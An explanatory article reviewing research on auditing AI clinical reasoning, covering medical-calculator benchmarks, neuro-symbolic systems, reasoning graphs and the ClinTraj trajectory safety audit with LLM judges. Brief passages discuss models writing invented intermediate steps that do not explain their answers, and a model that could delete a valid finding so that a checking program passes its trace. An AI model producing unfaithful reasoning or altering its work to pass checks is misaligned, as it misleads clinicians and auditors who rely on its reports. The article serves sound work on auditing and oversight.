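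More recent results also suggest that reading is the harder part. Krohn-Grimberghe gave two models the scoring rules along with each question. GLM-4.6V's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, and GLM-4.7's rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.2, with web search and other tools, then solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2 would score between 94.7% and 97.4% on the whole test, assuming it would also solve everything GLM-4.6V solved. These tests graded final answers, so the results aren't comparable with GPT-4o's 43.6%.

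GPT-5.2 failed 58 questions. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of these failures to faults in the benchmark and 29 to probable mistakes by the model in reading the notes or calculating. The other ten were too ambiguous to classify. Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark mostly measures memory for formulas and precise arithmetic, which doctors leave to a calculator. Taking the wrong laboratory value from a chart is a more serious mistake for a doctor than being unable to recall a formula.

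### Joining language models to rules and knowledge graphs

MedRaC leaves the arithmetic to ordinary software. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* describes a similar division of labour for rules written in prose, such as the eligibility criteria in a clinical protocol. The language model reads the text and records facts in a format derived from the official rules. A logic program applies the rules to those facts, so the same facts always lead to the same conclusion. In the stroke example, the model would record that the woman has diabetes, and the software would assign the point and calculate the total.

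Researchers call such combinations neuro-symbolic because they join a neural network to explicit symbols such as rules. Some of these systems use a knowledge graph, a network of medical concepts connected by labelled links, such as "treats" between a drug and a disease. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of these systems and sorted them by how much control the rules or graph have over the language model.

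| Design | How it works | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | The model extracts facts, and software processes them without checking them | 9% |
| Rule-guided generation | Rules limit what the model receives or is told to write, but nothing rejects its answer | 16% |
| Knowledge retrieval | The system adds facts from a graph to the prompt, and the model decides how to use them | 26% |
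| Iterative validation | Software checks the answer and can send it back for correction | 40% |

In iterative validation, the software returns a list of errors with each rejected answer, and the model tries again. If the model still fails after a set number of attempts, the system declines to answer. Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that systems improve more when the rules have more authority.

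The evidence for that trend is weak. Only 14 studies reported a comparison, and they used different tasks, measures and baselines. The ranges of improvement also overlap heavily, from 5.3% to 60.5% for iterative validation and from 3.7% to 125.6% for knowledge retrieval. In one prominent result, a system for diagnosing sleep disorders reached 99.5% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for a language model without logic rules. But the review lists Llama 3 as the system's model and GPT-3.5 as the comparison, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The review is also inconsistent about the risk of bias, which it rates as high for all 21 studies in the text but for only six in the table.

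Using rules or a graph doesn't guarantee a useful record. Only 12 of the 21 studies reported an explicit audit mechanism, and these varied widely. A system for nuclear medicine could show the full chain of logic behind a conclusion, so an auditor could repeat each inference. Others linked their answers to sources, which lets an auditor check the evidence but not how the system used it. Full traceability can also take a lot of work. Experts spent 18 months encoding one set of cancer-staging rules.

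Gorenshtein and colleagues found five recurring kinds of failure. In eight studies, the rules or graph had fallen behind current medical evidence. Seven reported trouble matching words in the notes to the right medical concept. One system, for example, failed to recognise "liver gunk". A British doctor's note calling the woman's mini-stroke a "funny turn" could cause the same problem. In six studies, false statements got past the constraints, including a claim that exercise had caused sepsis. Five reported high costs or delays, with one system costing 100 times as much to run as its baseline. In four, performance depended heavily on where developers set a threshold. These figures count the studies that reported each problem, so they don't show how often each failure occurs.

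Repeated checking creates another risk. Suppose the software reports that the woman's points add up to 5 but the stated total is 4. The model could correct the total or remove the point for diabetes, and either version would pass if the software checked only the trace. A log should therefore keep the rejected drafts so that an auditor can see what the model changed before its answer passed.

### Whether the steps produced the answer

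A well-formed trace doesn't prove that the total came from the steps if a language model wrote both. Wang and colleagues describe a response that gave the correct value after several invented intermediate steps. The written steps, at least in that response, can't be a full account of how the model got the answer.

The experiments that test free-text reasoning for faithfulness also work on a structured trace, which allows a more exact prediction. An auditor could change "hypertension" from yes to no and its point from 1 to 0, then let the model continue from there. If the model is adding up the listed points, the total should fall from 5 to 4. If it stays at 5 in most runs, the model is probably taking the total from somewhere else. As with free text, the auditor would need repeated runs of the unedited trace for comparison.

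There is no such doubt about a step that software carries out. When a program adds the points, the total comes from those points, just as MYCIN's conclusions came from its rules. But this guarantee covers only the addition. The model might have found diabetes in the list of diagnoses or guessed it from a prescription, and the total doesn't show which. The model may also ignore the score if it then recommends a treatment. For the stroke score, a sensible arrangement would be for the model to propose each fact with its source, the software to calculate the total, and a clinician to review the facts. The items marked "not found" deserve particular attention, because a missed mini-stroke would be among them.

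Simpler AI systems allow stronger guarantees. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) study classifiers that diagnose patients from a fixed list of yes-or-no features. Their method looks for a minimal set of features that guarantees the diagnosis, whatever the values of the others. This avoids a problem with deleting one feature at a time, which can be misleading when features are redundant. For example, suppose any two of three findings are enough for a classifier to diagnose a heart attack. If a patient has all three, deleting any one leaves the diagnosis unchanged, even though the diagnosis depends on these findings. The patient has three minimal explanations, one for each pair.

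Sonna and Grastien use these explanations to check whether a classifier relies on critical symptoms, which are enough for a clinician to make the diagnosis. If the classifier could reach the same diagnosis without the critical symptom, they count the case as misaligned, even though the diagnosis is correct. That standard seems too strict when the patient's other findings would also justify the diagnosis. The explanations are guaranteed to identify features that are sufficient for a decision, but the classifier may have used others as well. That guarantee also depends on a fixed list of features whose combinations a program can reason about. A language model reading a patient's notes has no such list, because the same mini-stroke could be described in countless ways.

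## Turning free-text reasoning into graphs that can be compared

A format like the stroke-score trace works only if the model uses it from the start, but most clinical reasoning traces are ordinary prose. A second model can convert that prose into a graph whose labelled links join findings to diagnoses. Software can then compare graphs from different cases. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, published in June 2026, the physician Nisarg Patel used this method to test whether language models reason in similar ways about similar patients.

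### From a trace to a graph

Patel used 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Clinicopathological Conferences, in which a specialist works through a difficult diagnosis. Five models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) each answered every case under three different prompts, which gave 750 traces. GPT-5.4 then read each trace and extracted five kinds of node:

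- clinical features, in the trace's own words
- diagnoses, with a confidence from 0 to 100
- semantic qualifiers, which restate a finding in general terms, such as "chronic" for a cough that has lasted three months
- discriminating features, which the trace uses to tell two or more diagnoses apart
- evidence references, such as a guideline or study that the trace cites.

An invented lung case shows how the seven kinds of link join these nodes. A man who has never smoked has a cough, weight loss and a cavity in one lung. The model's first list gives lung cancer a confidence of 60, tuberculosis 25 and fungal infection 10. When prompted to challenge its leading diagnosis, the model cites the brother's recent tuberculosis and ranks tuberculosis above lung cancer.

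| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | supports | Lung cancer |
| Never smoked | argues against | Lung cancer |
| Brother's tuberculosis | discriminates between | Lung cancer and tuberculosis |
| Brother's tuberculosis | triggered reflection | The model's review of its list |
| The review | demoted | Lung cancer, from 60 to 35 |
| The review | promoted | Tuberculosis, from 25 to 55 |
| The review | unchanged | Fungal infection, at 10 |

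The graph shows a reviewer that, according to the trace, one fact changed the leading diagnosis, and the reviewer can check that fact in the patient's chart. The extractor is allowed to record only relationships stated in the trace, so the graph is no better than the trace as evidence of what produced the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) drew similar graphs for maths, science and argumentation tasks, and found that the links in the text did not match measurements of which steps influenced later ones inside the model.

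### Checking the extraction

Patel checked 30 graphs against their traces and found that 98.4% of the links in the graphs were correct (precision) and that the graphs captured 94.8% of the links they should have contained (recall). Both figures are high, but they come from one physician, who also designed the system.

Other groups have used more reviewers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement between people who labelled the same 25 traces from AI research agents. Lee and colleagues had two people independently label each of 31 traces. Their agreement on the links was 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

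Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that an extractor's score depends on how it is checked. The links from their automatic extractor had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.646 against graphs that people drew from scratch. On another set of traces, where people corrected the extractor's own graphs, the score was 0.869. People who start from a finished graph may accept choices that they would not have made alone. A harder test of Patel's extractor would have a second physician draw the graphs without seeing the machine's version.

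### Scoring the similarity of two graphs

Patel's comparison relies on Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items they contain together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one graph lists cough, weight loss, lung cavity and night sweats, and another lists cough, weight loss, lung mass and fever. They share two of six different findings, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. If the second graph says "lost 8 kg" instead of "weight loss", exact matching gives only one shared finding out of seven, and the overlap falls to 0.14 even though the patients' symptoms are the same.

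The full similarity score is a weighted average of five parts. Three are Jaccard overlaps for features, diagnoses and qualifiers. The other two measure form by comparing how often small patterns of links occur and how deep the reasoning is. Patel also reports a content score, which averages only the three overlaps.

To find out what counts as a high or low score, Patel made several reference comparisons.

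| Graphs compared | Full score | Content score |
|---|---|---|
| Same trace, extracted with and without the correct diagnosis in the prompt | 0.862 | 0.514 |
| Same trace, same extractor run twice | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| Same trace, two different extractors | 0.593 | 0.125 |
| Graphs with their labels shuffled | 0.466 | about 0.001 |
| Dissimilar cases | 0.458 | 0.0007 |
| Clinically similar cases | 0.456 | 0.0021 |

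The extractor normally sees the correct diagnosis, which could have biased its graphs, but withholding the diagnosis changed them no more than rerunning the extractor did. Switching the extractor from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.7 changed the graphs much more. The two extractors' graphs of the same trace had a content score of only 0.125, even though a physician had approved nearly all the links in the sample these traces came from. Both sets of graphs could be accurate if the extractors chose different details or worded them differently.

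The content score also understates agreement because it records zero overlap for qualifiers when neither graph has any. Two identical graphs without qualifiers would therefore score 0.67. That may explain some of the gap between 0.432 and a perfect score, but it can't explain a score as low as 0.125. Each of these checks used only 10 to 20 traces.

### Whether similar cases produce similar graphs

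Patel's hypothesis comes from research on how doctors think. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2015), in *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning*, describe an illness script as a network of knowledge about a disease, covering its mechanisms, the conditions that favour it, and its signs and symptoms. A young woman's slow-onset, one-sided headache may activate a doctor's migraine script. If she also has a fever, the script for a brain abscess comes to mind. If language models have something like these scripts, the graphs of their reasoning should be more alike for similar patients than for dissimilar ones.

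Patel grouped the cases mainly by organ system, which gave 53 similar pairs and 1,172 dissimilar pairs for each model and prompt. Across all models and prompts, similarity averaged 0.475 for similar pairs and 0.472 for dissimilar ones. Patel tested this gap for each of the 15 combinations of model and prompt by randomly reassigning the cases to groups 10,000 times and counting how often a gap at least as large appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both under the baseline prompt, passed the usual threshold of 0.05. But about one of the 15 tests would be expected to pass by chance, and neither result met the stricter threshold of 0.0033 that allows for this.

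The result looks like evidence that the models reason inconsistently, but the full score could hardly have detected consistency. Graphs with shuffled labels scored 0.466, slightly more than real graphs of similar cases. The breakdown for similar cases shows why. (These figures compare graphs across models under one prompt, so the total differs from 0.475.)

| Part of the score | Similar cases | Dissimilar cases |
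|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Diagnosis overlap | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Qualifier overlap | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Patterns of links | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Depth | 0.976 | 0.977 |

The two measures of form account for about 0.40 of the 0.456 total. Another 0.05 comes from a rule in the full score that treats two graphs without qualifiers as a perfect match on qualifiers. Shared findings and diagnoses contribute less than 0.002.

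The high scores for form are unsurprising, since every trace was produced for the same kind of task and the extractor applied the same rules to each. Lee and colleagues found that patterns of links clustered by task more than by model. Form is also unlikely to reveal an illness script. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, a review of studies that included doctors thinking aloud, concludes that expert performance depends on the content of reasoning rather than on a particular process.

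The near-zero content scores are harder to interpret. They may partly reflect real differences, because two lung cases can involve different diseases with few findings in common. But an overlap of 0.004 between lists of diagnoses seems too low, because lists for two difficult lung cases would often share an entry such as tuberculosis. That match would be missed if one graph called it "pulmonary TB". Patel tried matching features by meaning, using software that represents each phrase as a list of numbers and compares the lists, but this raised feature overlap for similar cases only from 0.002 to 0.003. The software required a similarity of at least 0.85 to count a match, which may be too strict for short clinical phrases.

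Patel also found an average similarity of 0.488 between models that were both right and 0.484 between models that were both wrong, and suggests that graph structure captures something that accuracy doesn't. But a score that barely responds to content would give the same result. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, trained a classifier to predict from a graph's structure whether the answer was correct. On graduate-level science questions, it was right 65% to 71% of the time for three small models, compared with 58% to 66% for a prediction based on length. Structure therefore carries some information about accuracy, at least on those questions.

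*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models separately on their diagnoses and on how well the content of their reasoning matched that of an expert panel. Across 3,033 responses, the two scores never differed by three points or more. The scores would also rise together if the models wrote standard reasons to fit their diagnoses, so this result does not rule out superficial pattern matching, contrary to the paper's claim.

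### The missing human comparison

Patel did not ask physicians to reason through the same cases, so nobody knows how large a gap experts would show between similar and dissimilar cases. Theirs might be small too. Lubarsky and colleagues stress that illness scripts are idiosyncratic, which is why experts often approach similar problems differently. *Clinical Reasoning*, an overview for medical educators, notes that even a single doctor's performance within the same area of medicine can vary with fatigue, stress and recent patients.

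Models can also be more consistent than physicians. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians and models rated preventive measures for the same patients. For one patient, the median standard deviation of the ratings was 0.77 for physicians and 0.40 for models in the longer visit, and 1.39 and 0.55 in the shorter visit. Ratings are much simpler than reasoning traces, and consistent ratings can still be wrong, but the comparison shows that doctors can't be assumed to set a high standard of consistency.

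Patel collected only one trace for each combination of model, case and prompt, so the study also lacks a comparison between repeated answers to the same case. If two traces from one model on one patient also scored about 0.47, the score would be a poor measure of differences between patients.

Patel correctly treats the finding as evidence against consistency detectable with a measure of limited reliability, not as proof that the reasoning has no organising structure. The paper's subtitle, which ends "Reveals Competence Without Consistency", is a stronger claim. Patel also warns that an audit of one representative case may not apply to similar cases. This is sensible advice for any audit, but these graphs don't establish it.

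### What reflection prompts change

One of Patel's three prompts asked for structured reflection, which resembles a method that doctors use. In the version described in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor gives an initial diagnosis, lists the findings for and against it and any expected findings that are absent, then does the same for the alternatives. The paper cites two reviews that found this method among the most effective ways to improve diagnostic accuracy. However, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found no benefit among 186 students.

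The reflection prompt increased the explicit analysis of discriminating features in Patel's traces by 33%, but the graphs for similar cases were still no more alike than those for dissimilar cases. The increase gives reviewers more stated reasons to check. However, it may only show that the models followed the instruction, because counting discriminating features doesn't show whether they discriminate correctly.

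Reflection may have lowered the similarity score partly because of how missing qualifiers are scored. For similar cases, the average fell from 0.482 under the baseline prompt to 0.460 under the reflection prompt. Two graphs automatically match on qualifiers if neither has any, so a model that used qualifiers to summarise its findings better would look less consistent. Qualifiers appeared in 28% of the reflection graphs and 20% of the baseline graphs, and the resulting loss of automatic matches would alone lower the score by about 0.012, more than half of the fall.

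Asking a model to review its own reasoning doesn't reliably improve its answers either. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o do this up to ten times. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.8% on MedQA, but fell from 91.4% to 90.6% on Spanish specialist exams and from 70.8% to 69.0% on questions about research abstracts. In more than 85% of cases, the model approved its first answer without changes. Newer models may review their work better.

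### What a reviewer can use now

Graphs are currently more useful for reading a single trace than for comparing cases. A reviewer can look for a diagnosis that has no findings against it in the graph, which may be a sign of premature closure, or for an abnormal result that is not linked to anything. The reviewer can also check whether an error affected the final answer. Lee and colleagues found that most wrong steps in reasoning models' traces did not feed into the final answer.

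Patel's extraction rules limit one of these uses. Every node must have at least one link, so an assertion that the trace never connects to the case must be dropped or given a link. Such assertions may be common. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, built an audit to find them and tested it on 40 real paediatric urology cases. A language model first judges which earlier statements support each later one. Software then works backwards from each statement to check whether its support leads to the patient's details. Between 38% and 46% of the statements had no usable support, depending on which model judged the links.

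In one case, a boy had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening. The model's trace moved towards reassurance and no further imaging. The audit found nothing in the trace to support the model's claims that the discomfort would resolve by itself. The physician wanted to have the boy's urine stream assessed and follow-up imaging done, and thought he might need surgery.

Two physicians had labelled all 305 statements, and the published rates imply that they judged 160 sound and 145 problematic. The table compares the best version of the audit with language models that judged the statements directly.

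| Method | Problematic statements flagged | Sound statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Graph audit using GPT-OSS-120B | 93 of 145 | 76 of 160 |
| GPT-OSS-120B judging directly | 30 of 145 | 8 of 160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging directly | 59 of 145 | 16 of 160 |

Kohli and colleagues conclude that their audit is more reliable because it scores highest on a measure that penalises accepting nearly everything. But only 55% of the statements it flagged were problematic, compared with 48% of all statements, so a reviewer learns little from a flag. Of the statements Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged, 79% were problematic. The audit catches more problems, but it also wrongly flags almost half the sound statements.

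As with the stroke-score trace, reasoning with a sound structure can still rest on false findings, so a reviewer has to check the findings against the chart. Banfi and colleagues' structural classifier correctly identified only about 8% of the steps that contained invented or incorrect claims.

### What better matching would need to show

Comparing two accounts of the same case avoids the problem of defining similar cases. *Closing Reasoning Gaps in Clinical Agents with Differential Reasoning Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a graph of a model's reasoning with a reference graph drawn from sources such as a physician's explanation. A language model matches the nodes by meaning, so "lost 8 kg" can match "weight loss". It then lists what the first graph leaves out, what it adds without support and where its links differ. For an elderly patient who has fallen, the list might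 show that the model ignored that she lives alone. Omitted or unsupported actions count twice as much as facts because they are more likely to affect care.

The researchers turned these differences into written advice and gave the most relevant advice to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before each new case. Its accuracy in predicting whether emergency patients would return and be admitted rose from 57% to 81%. Most of that gain may not depend on graphs, since giving the model three worked examples from the same data raised accuracy to 78%. The matching also made mistakes. In one case that clinicians reviewed, it labeled the model's correct prediction as wrong.

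Before anyone uses graph similarity to judge a model's consistency, the matching should pass simpler tests. Two extractors should produce nearly the same content from one trace, and shuffling the labels should reduce the score almost to zero. Rewording a case should leave the graph largely unchanged. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) applies the same test to diagnoses, rewording cases without changing their clinical meaning. Changing one decisive finding, such as the brother's tuberculosis, should alter the links that depend on it and few others.

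The comparison between patients should also group cases by disease, or by a diagnostic problem such as a lung cavity, which would test for illness scripts more directly than grouping them by organ system. Physicians should think aloud through the same cases, and the same extractor should convert their words into graphs. If the physicians' graphs were clearly more alike for similar patients and the models' graphs were not, that would be good evidence that physicians and models reason differently.

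## Auditing each decision as a case unfolds

A reasoning graph covers a single answer, but hospital care involves a series of decisions, most of which doctors make before all the results are in. ClinTraj, an audit published by Chen and colleagues in November 2026, rates every decision in such a series for the harm it could cause. Its headline figure is 55.2% for unsafe routes to a correct diagnosis. How alarming that is depends on what counted as harm, who judged it and how many decisions each case contained.

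### Replaying an admission

The audit covers 300 cases. Ninety-six are admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital. Another 96, with a similar mix of heart conditions, come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified US hospital records. The other 108 are short teaching cases from ASCENT, a public benchmark that covers several specialties and reveals each case in stages. The audit tested seven AI systems on the Chinese cases and four of those seven on the other two sets as well.

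A hospital chart mixes results with opinions and plans, often without dates. For the Chinese records, a language model divided the account of each stay into single events, such as a blood test or a scan. It attached to each event an exact quotation and the first day staff could have known about it. When the day was uncertain, the researchers used the latest plausible one, so that misdated evidence would tend to appear too late rather than too early. They also hid the doctors' assessments and plans.

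Each day that brought new results became a checkpoint. At each one, the AI system received the evidence so far and its own earlier decisions. It then had to list candidate diagnoses, recommend tests and treatments, and say where the patient should go next, such as home or a monitored bed. At the last checkpoint it also gave a final diagnosis.

The replay doesn't change in response to the system's recommendations. If the system orders a scan that the real doctors never ordered, it gets no result. If it withholds a drug that they gave, the drug still appears in the record at the next checkpoint. A trajectory is therefore a series of recommendations about a patient whom the real doctors are treating, and it can't show what would have happened under the AI's plan.

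Withholding later evidence makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues also gave five models the complete record of each Chinese case from the start and asked what they would have decided at each checkpoint. In about half of the decisions before the last checkpoint, the models explicitly relied on results that didn't exist yet. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output, found an unacceptable decision in 88.7% of these trajectories, compared with 55.3% when the evidence arrived in stages. The share of acceptable final diagnoses was almost the same, at 77.8% and 77.4%, so testing only final diagnoses would have missed the problem.

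These cases mostly test how a system manages heart disease, and only occasionally whether it can recognise it, because the diagnosis was often easy to find. In 79 of the 96 Chinese cases, the admission note already contained a diagnosis from the referring doctor. Even with staged evidence, 87.4% of the decisions before the last checkpoint named the documented final diagnosis.

### Rating validity and harm separately

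ClinTraj splits each decision into diagnostic statements, tests, treatments, plans for where the patient goes, and factual claims. It also lists necessary actions that the system left out. Each part receives two ratings. Clinical validity is 2 for acceptable, 1 for suboptimal but defensible, and 0 for unacceptable. Potential harm is 0 for none, 1 for minor and reversible effects, 2 for significant harm such as a delayed treatment, and 3 for a credible risk of death or permanent injury.

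The whole decision receives the lowest validity rating and the highest harm rating of any of its parts. The invented case of a man with chest pain at rest and unexplained mild anaemia illustrates this.

| Part of the decision | Validity | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects a blocked coronary artery | 2 | 0 |
| Orders a thyroid scan for no clear reason | 0 | 1 |
| Starts a blood thinner despite the anaemia | 1 | 2 |
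| Whole decision | 0 | 2 |

The scan is unjustified but nearly harmless, while the blood thinner is defensible but could cause serious bleeding. A single error score would hide that difference. Chen and colleagues call a decision potentially unsafe if its harm rating is 2 or 3, regardless of its validity.

Omissions need an extra rule, because a system that never mentions a test would otherwise fail at every checkpoint. An omission counts as unacceptable only if the action was due at that checkpoint or the system explicitly declined it. For each disease, cardiologists and surgeons also wrote a guide with suggested harm levels. In the guide for chronic coronary disease, sending a patient home with unresolved signs of poor blood flow to the heart rates 2 or 3, while a delay in reviewing preventive medicines usually rates 0 or 1.

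### Judging a decision without hindsight

Knowing how a case ended changes how people judge the care. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) prepared pairs of anaesthetic cases that were identical except for the severity of the patient's injury. Experienced anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe.

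The effect has persisted in recent experiments. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in several short cases. For a patient with abdominal pain, 88% called the care adequate when told of a good outcome, 84% when not told the outcome, and 44% when told of a bad one. Knowing about the bad outcome also raised their estimate of how likely it had been, from 15% to 32%. This matters for ClinTraj because rating potential harm requires a similar estimate. In a headache case where the care had been excellent, the doctors' ratings didn't vary with the outcome.

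Knowing how a case turned out can change a supervisor's grade from a pass to a fail. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to grade trainee doctors' diagnostic decisions out of 10, where 6 is the usual Dutch pass mark. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a clot in the lung. Across six such cases, the average grade was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the trainee's diagnosis proved wrong, though the trainee's reasoning was identical.

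AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website, advises hiding the outcome from anyone who classifies diagnostic mistakes. Chen and colleagues show raters the final diagnosis, so they need other ways to limit hindsight bias. They don't penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supports it. A rating of moderate or severe harm also requires a credible consequence for that patient. The human raters see the checkpoints in order, without later results or the real doctors' later actions, and can't change earlier ratings.

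These precautions are sensible, and a diagnosis is probably less distracting than news of a death. But no second group rated the same decisions without knowing the diagnosis, so it is unclear how much hindsight bias remains.

### Who decides what is harmful

The LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, rated all 1,289 trajectories. Human raters then checked a sample of 300. Three raters from a pool of ten people with clinical backgrounds scored every decision independently, and the middle score became the reference label. A senior physician set the label instead for the 23% of decisions where the scores were far apart or a rater disputed a critical treatment or discharge.

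The judge and the human raters had very different standards. The judge called 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, while the human reference standard put the figure at 23.5%. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between them with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With these two rates, the judge and the reference standard would agree on half of all decisions by chance. Their kappa was 0.21, which implies that they agreed on about 60%. The full breakdown can be calculated from the same figures.

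| | Reference standard: unsafe | Reference standard: not unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 17% | 33% |
| Judge: not unsafe | 6.5% | 43.5% |

About two-thirds of the judge's warnings were therefore false alarms under the reference standard. The judge also missed more than a quarter of the decisions that were unsafe under that standard, so making the judge less strict would not solve the problem. Other judges had different thresholds. On a subset of correctly diagnosed hospital trajectories, Qwen flagged a potentially unsafe decision in 98.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 74.5%.

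The human raters often disagreed with one another too. On a similar scale, agreement among the three raters was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.23 on the level of harm. In a separate pilot, all ten raters judged the same 50 decisions. Their agreement was 0.16 on whether a decision carried moderate or severe potential harm and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Chen and colleagues conclude that a safety rate holds only relative to a stated standard. A hospital using different raters might get a noticeably different safety rate from the same decisions.

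### How often a correct diagnosis hid an unsafe decision

The main measure is the share of acceptable final diagnoses that followed at least one potentially unsafe decision:

Unsafe share = Σ wEU / Σ wE

For each trajectory, E is 1 if the final diagnosis was acceptable and 0 if it wasn't. U is 1 if any decision before the last checkpoint was potentially unsafe. The researchers deliberately sampled more of the trajectories that the judge had flagged, and the weight w corrects for this. If they reviewed 20 of 100 similar trajectories, for example, each of the 20 counts as five.

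The unsafe share was 55.2% for the Chinese hospital, 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. The samples were small, and the 95% interval for the Chinese hospital's figure runs from 42.9% to 66.9%. Severe potential harm was much less common, at 11.3% of the Chinese hospital's trajectories with an acceptable diagnosis.

A potentially unsafe decision can also be a reasonable one. Only 24.8% of those hospital trajectories included a decision that was unacceptable under the reference standard. So in more than half of the trajectories with a potentially unsafe decision, every decision before the last checkpoint was at least defensible. Some of the decisions behind the headline figure may carry risks that a careful doctor would accept, such as the chance of bleeding from a blood thinner.

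Chen and colleagues say that the systems rank differently on diagnostic accuracy than on safety. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of hospital trajectories, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. The physicians' sample wasn't designed to compare individual systems, so these estimates depend partly on the judge's labels. The judge's own ratings of the five single models are as follows.

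| Model | Acceptable final diagnosis | Of these, with a potentially unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.4% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.0% | 90.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 54.7% | 100.0% |

Gemma diagnosed more accurately than DeepSeek but made unsafe decisions more often. With only 96 cases, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The most accurate model was also the safest, and the least accurate was the least safe, so accuracy is some guide to safety. But a hospital choosing between DeepSeek and MedGemma would learn little about which is safer from their similar diagnostic scores.

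*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 AI agents that search patient records, using 750 real cases, and found a related problem. For some agents, up to a fifth of the correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case writers had ruled out.

### Why longer cases look less safe

A case with more decisions offers more chances to make an unsafe one. If each decision independently has a 25% chance of being unsafe, a case with four decisions has a 68% chance of including at least one unsafe decision (1 − 0.75⁴). With two decisions, the chance is 44%.

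The cases averaged 4.8 checkpoints in the Chinese hospital, 5.8 in MIMIC-IV and 2.7 in ASCENT, and the three unsafe shares rank in the same order. The last checkpoint in each case doesn't count towards the unsafe share, so the average number of checkpoints that count is one lower for each source. The table gives the risk per decision that would produce each unsafe share if decisions were independent. It covers only the three single models that ran on all the sources, which raises the hospital's unsafe share to 63.6%.

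| Source | Decisions counted per case | Unsafe share | Implied risk per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 3.76 | 63.6% | 24% |
| MIMIC-IV | 4.76 | 76.2% | 26% |
| ASCENT | 1.67 | 39.6% | 26% |

By this rough calculation, length could explain nearly all of the difference between the sources, so the higher figure for MIMIC-IV is not good evidence that the models handled American patients less safely.

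Chen and colleagues argue that their results don't depend on trajectory length, because 40.5% of the correctly diagnosed hospital trajectories already included an unsafe decision within the first two checkpoints. This shows that unsafe decisions are common early in a stay. But later checkpoints account for the entire rise from 40.5% to the headline figure of 55.2%, so length still affects that figure.

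Rating mistakes accumulate in the same way. If raters wrongly marked 10% of safe decisions as unsafe, 34% of cases with four safe decisions would count as unsafe. Given how often the raters disagreed about harm, this could have inflated all three figures. The share of unsafe cases is worth reporting because the whole stay matters to the patient, but a rate per decision is fairer for comparing hospitals or types of case.

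### Actions that the systems left out

In the Chinese hospital cases, the most common failure was omitting a time-critical action (42.0%), followed by premature closure (15.0%). Omitted actions accounted for 40% of the potentially unsafe ratings, compared with 21% for treatments and 17% for plans about where the patient should go.

Omissions dominate in single consultations as well. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built from 100 questions of the kind that doctors at Stanford send to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

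In tests run in 2026, AI systems made a potentially severe error in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every AI system did better, but the weakest reduced that risk by only about a third.

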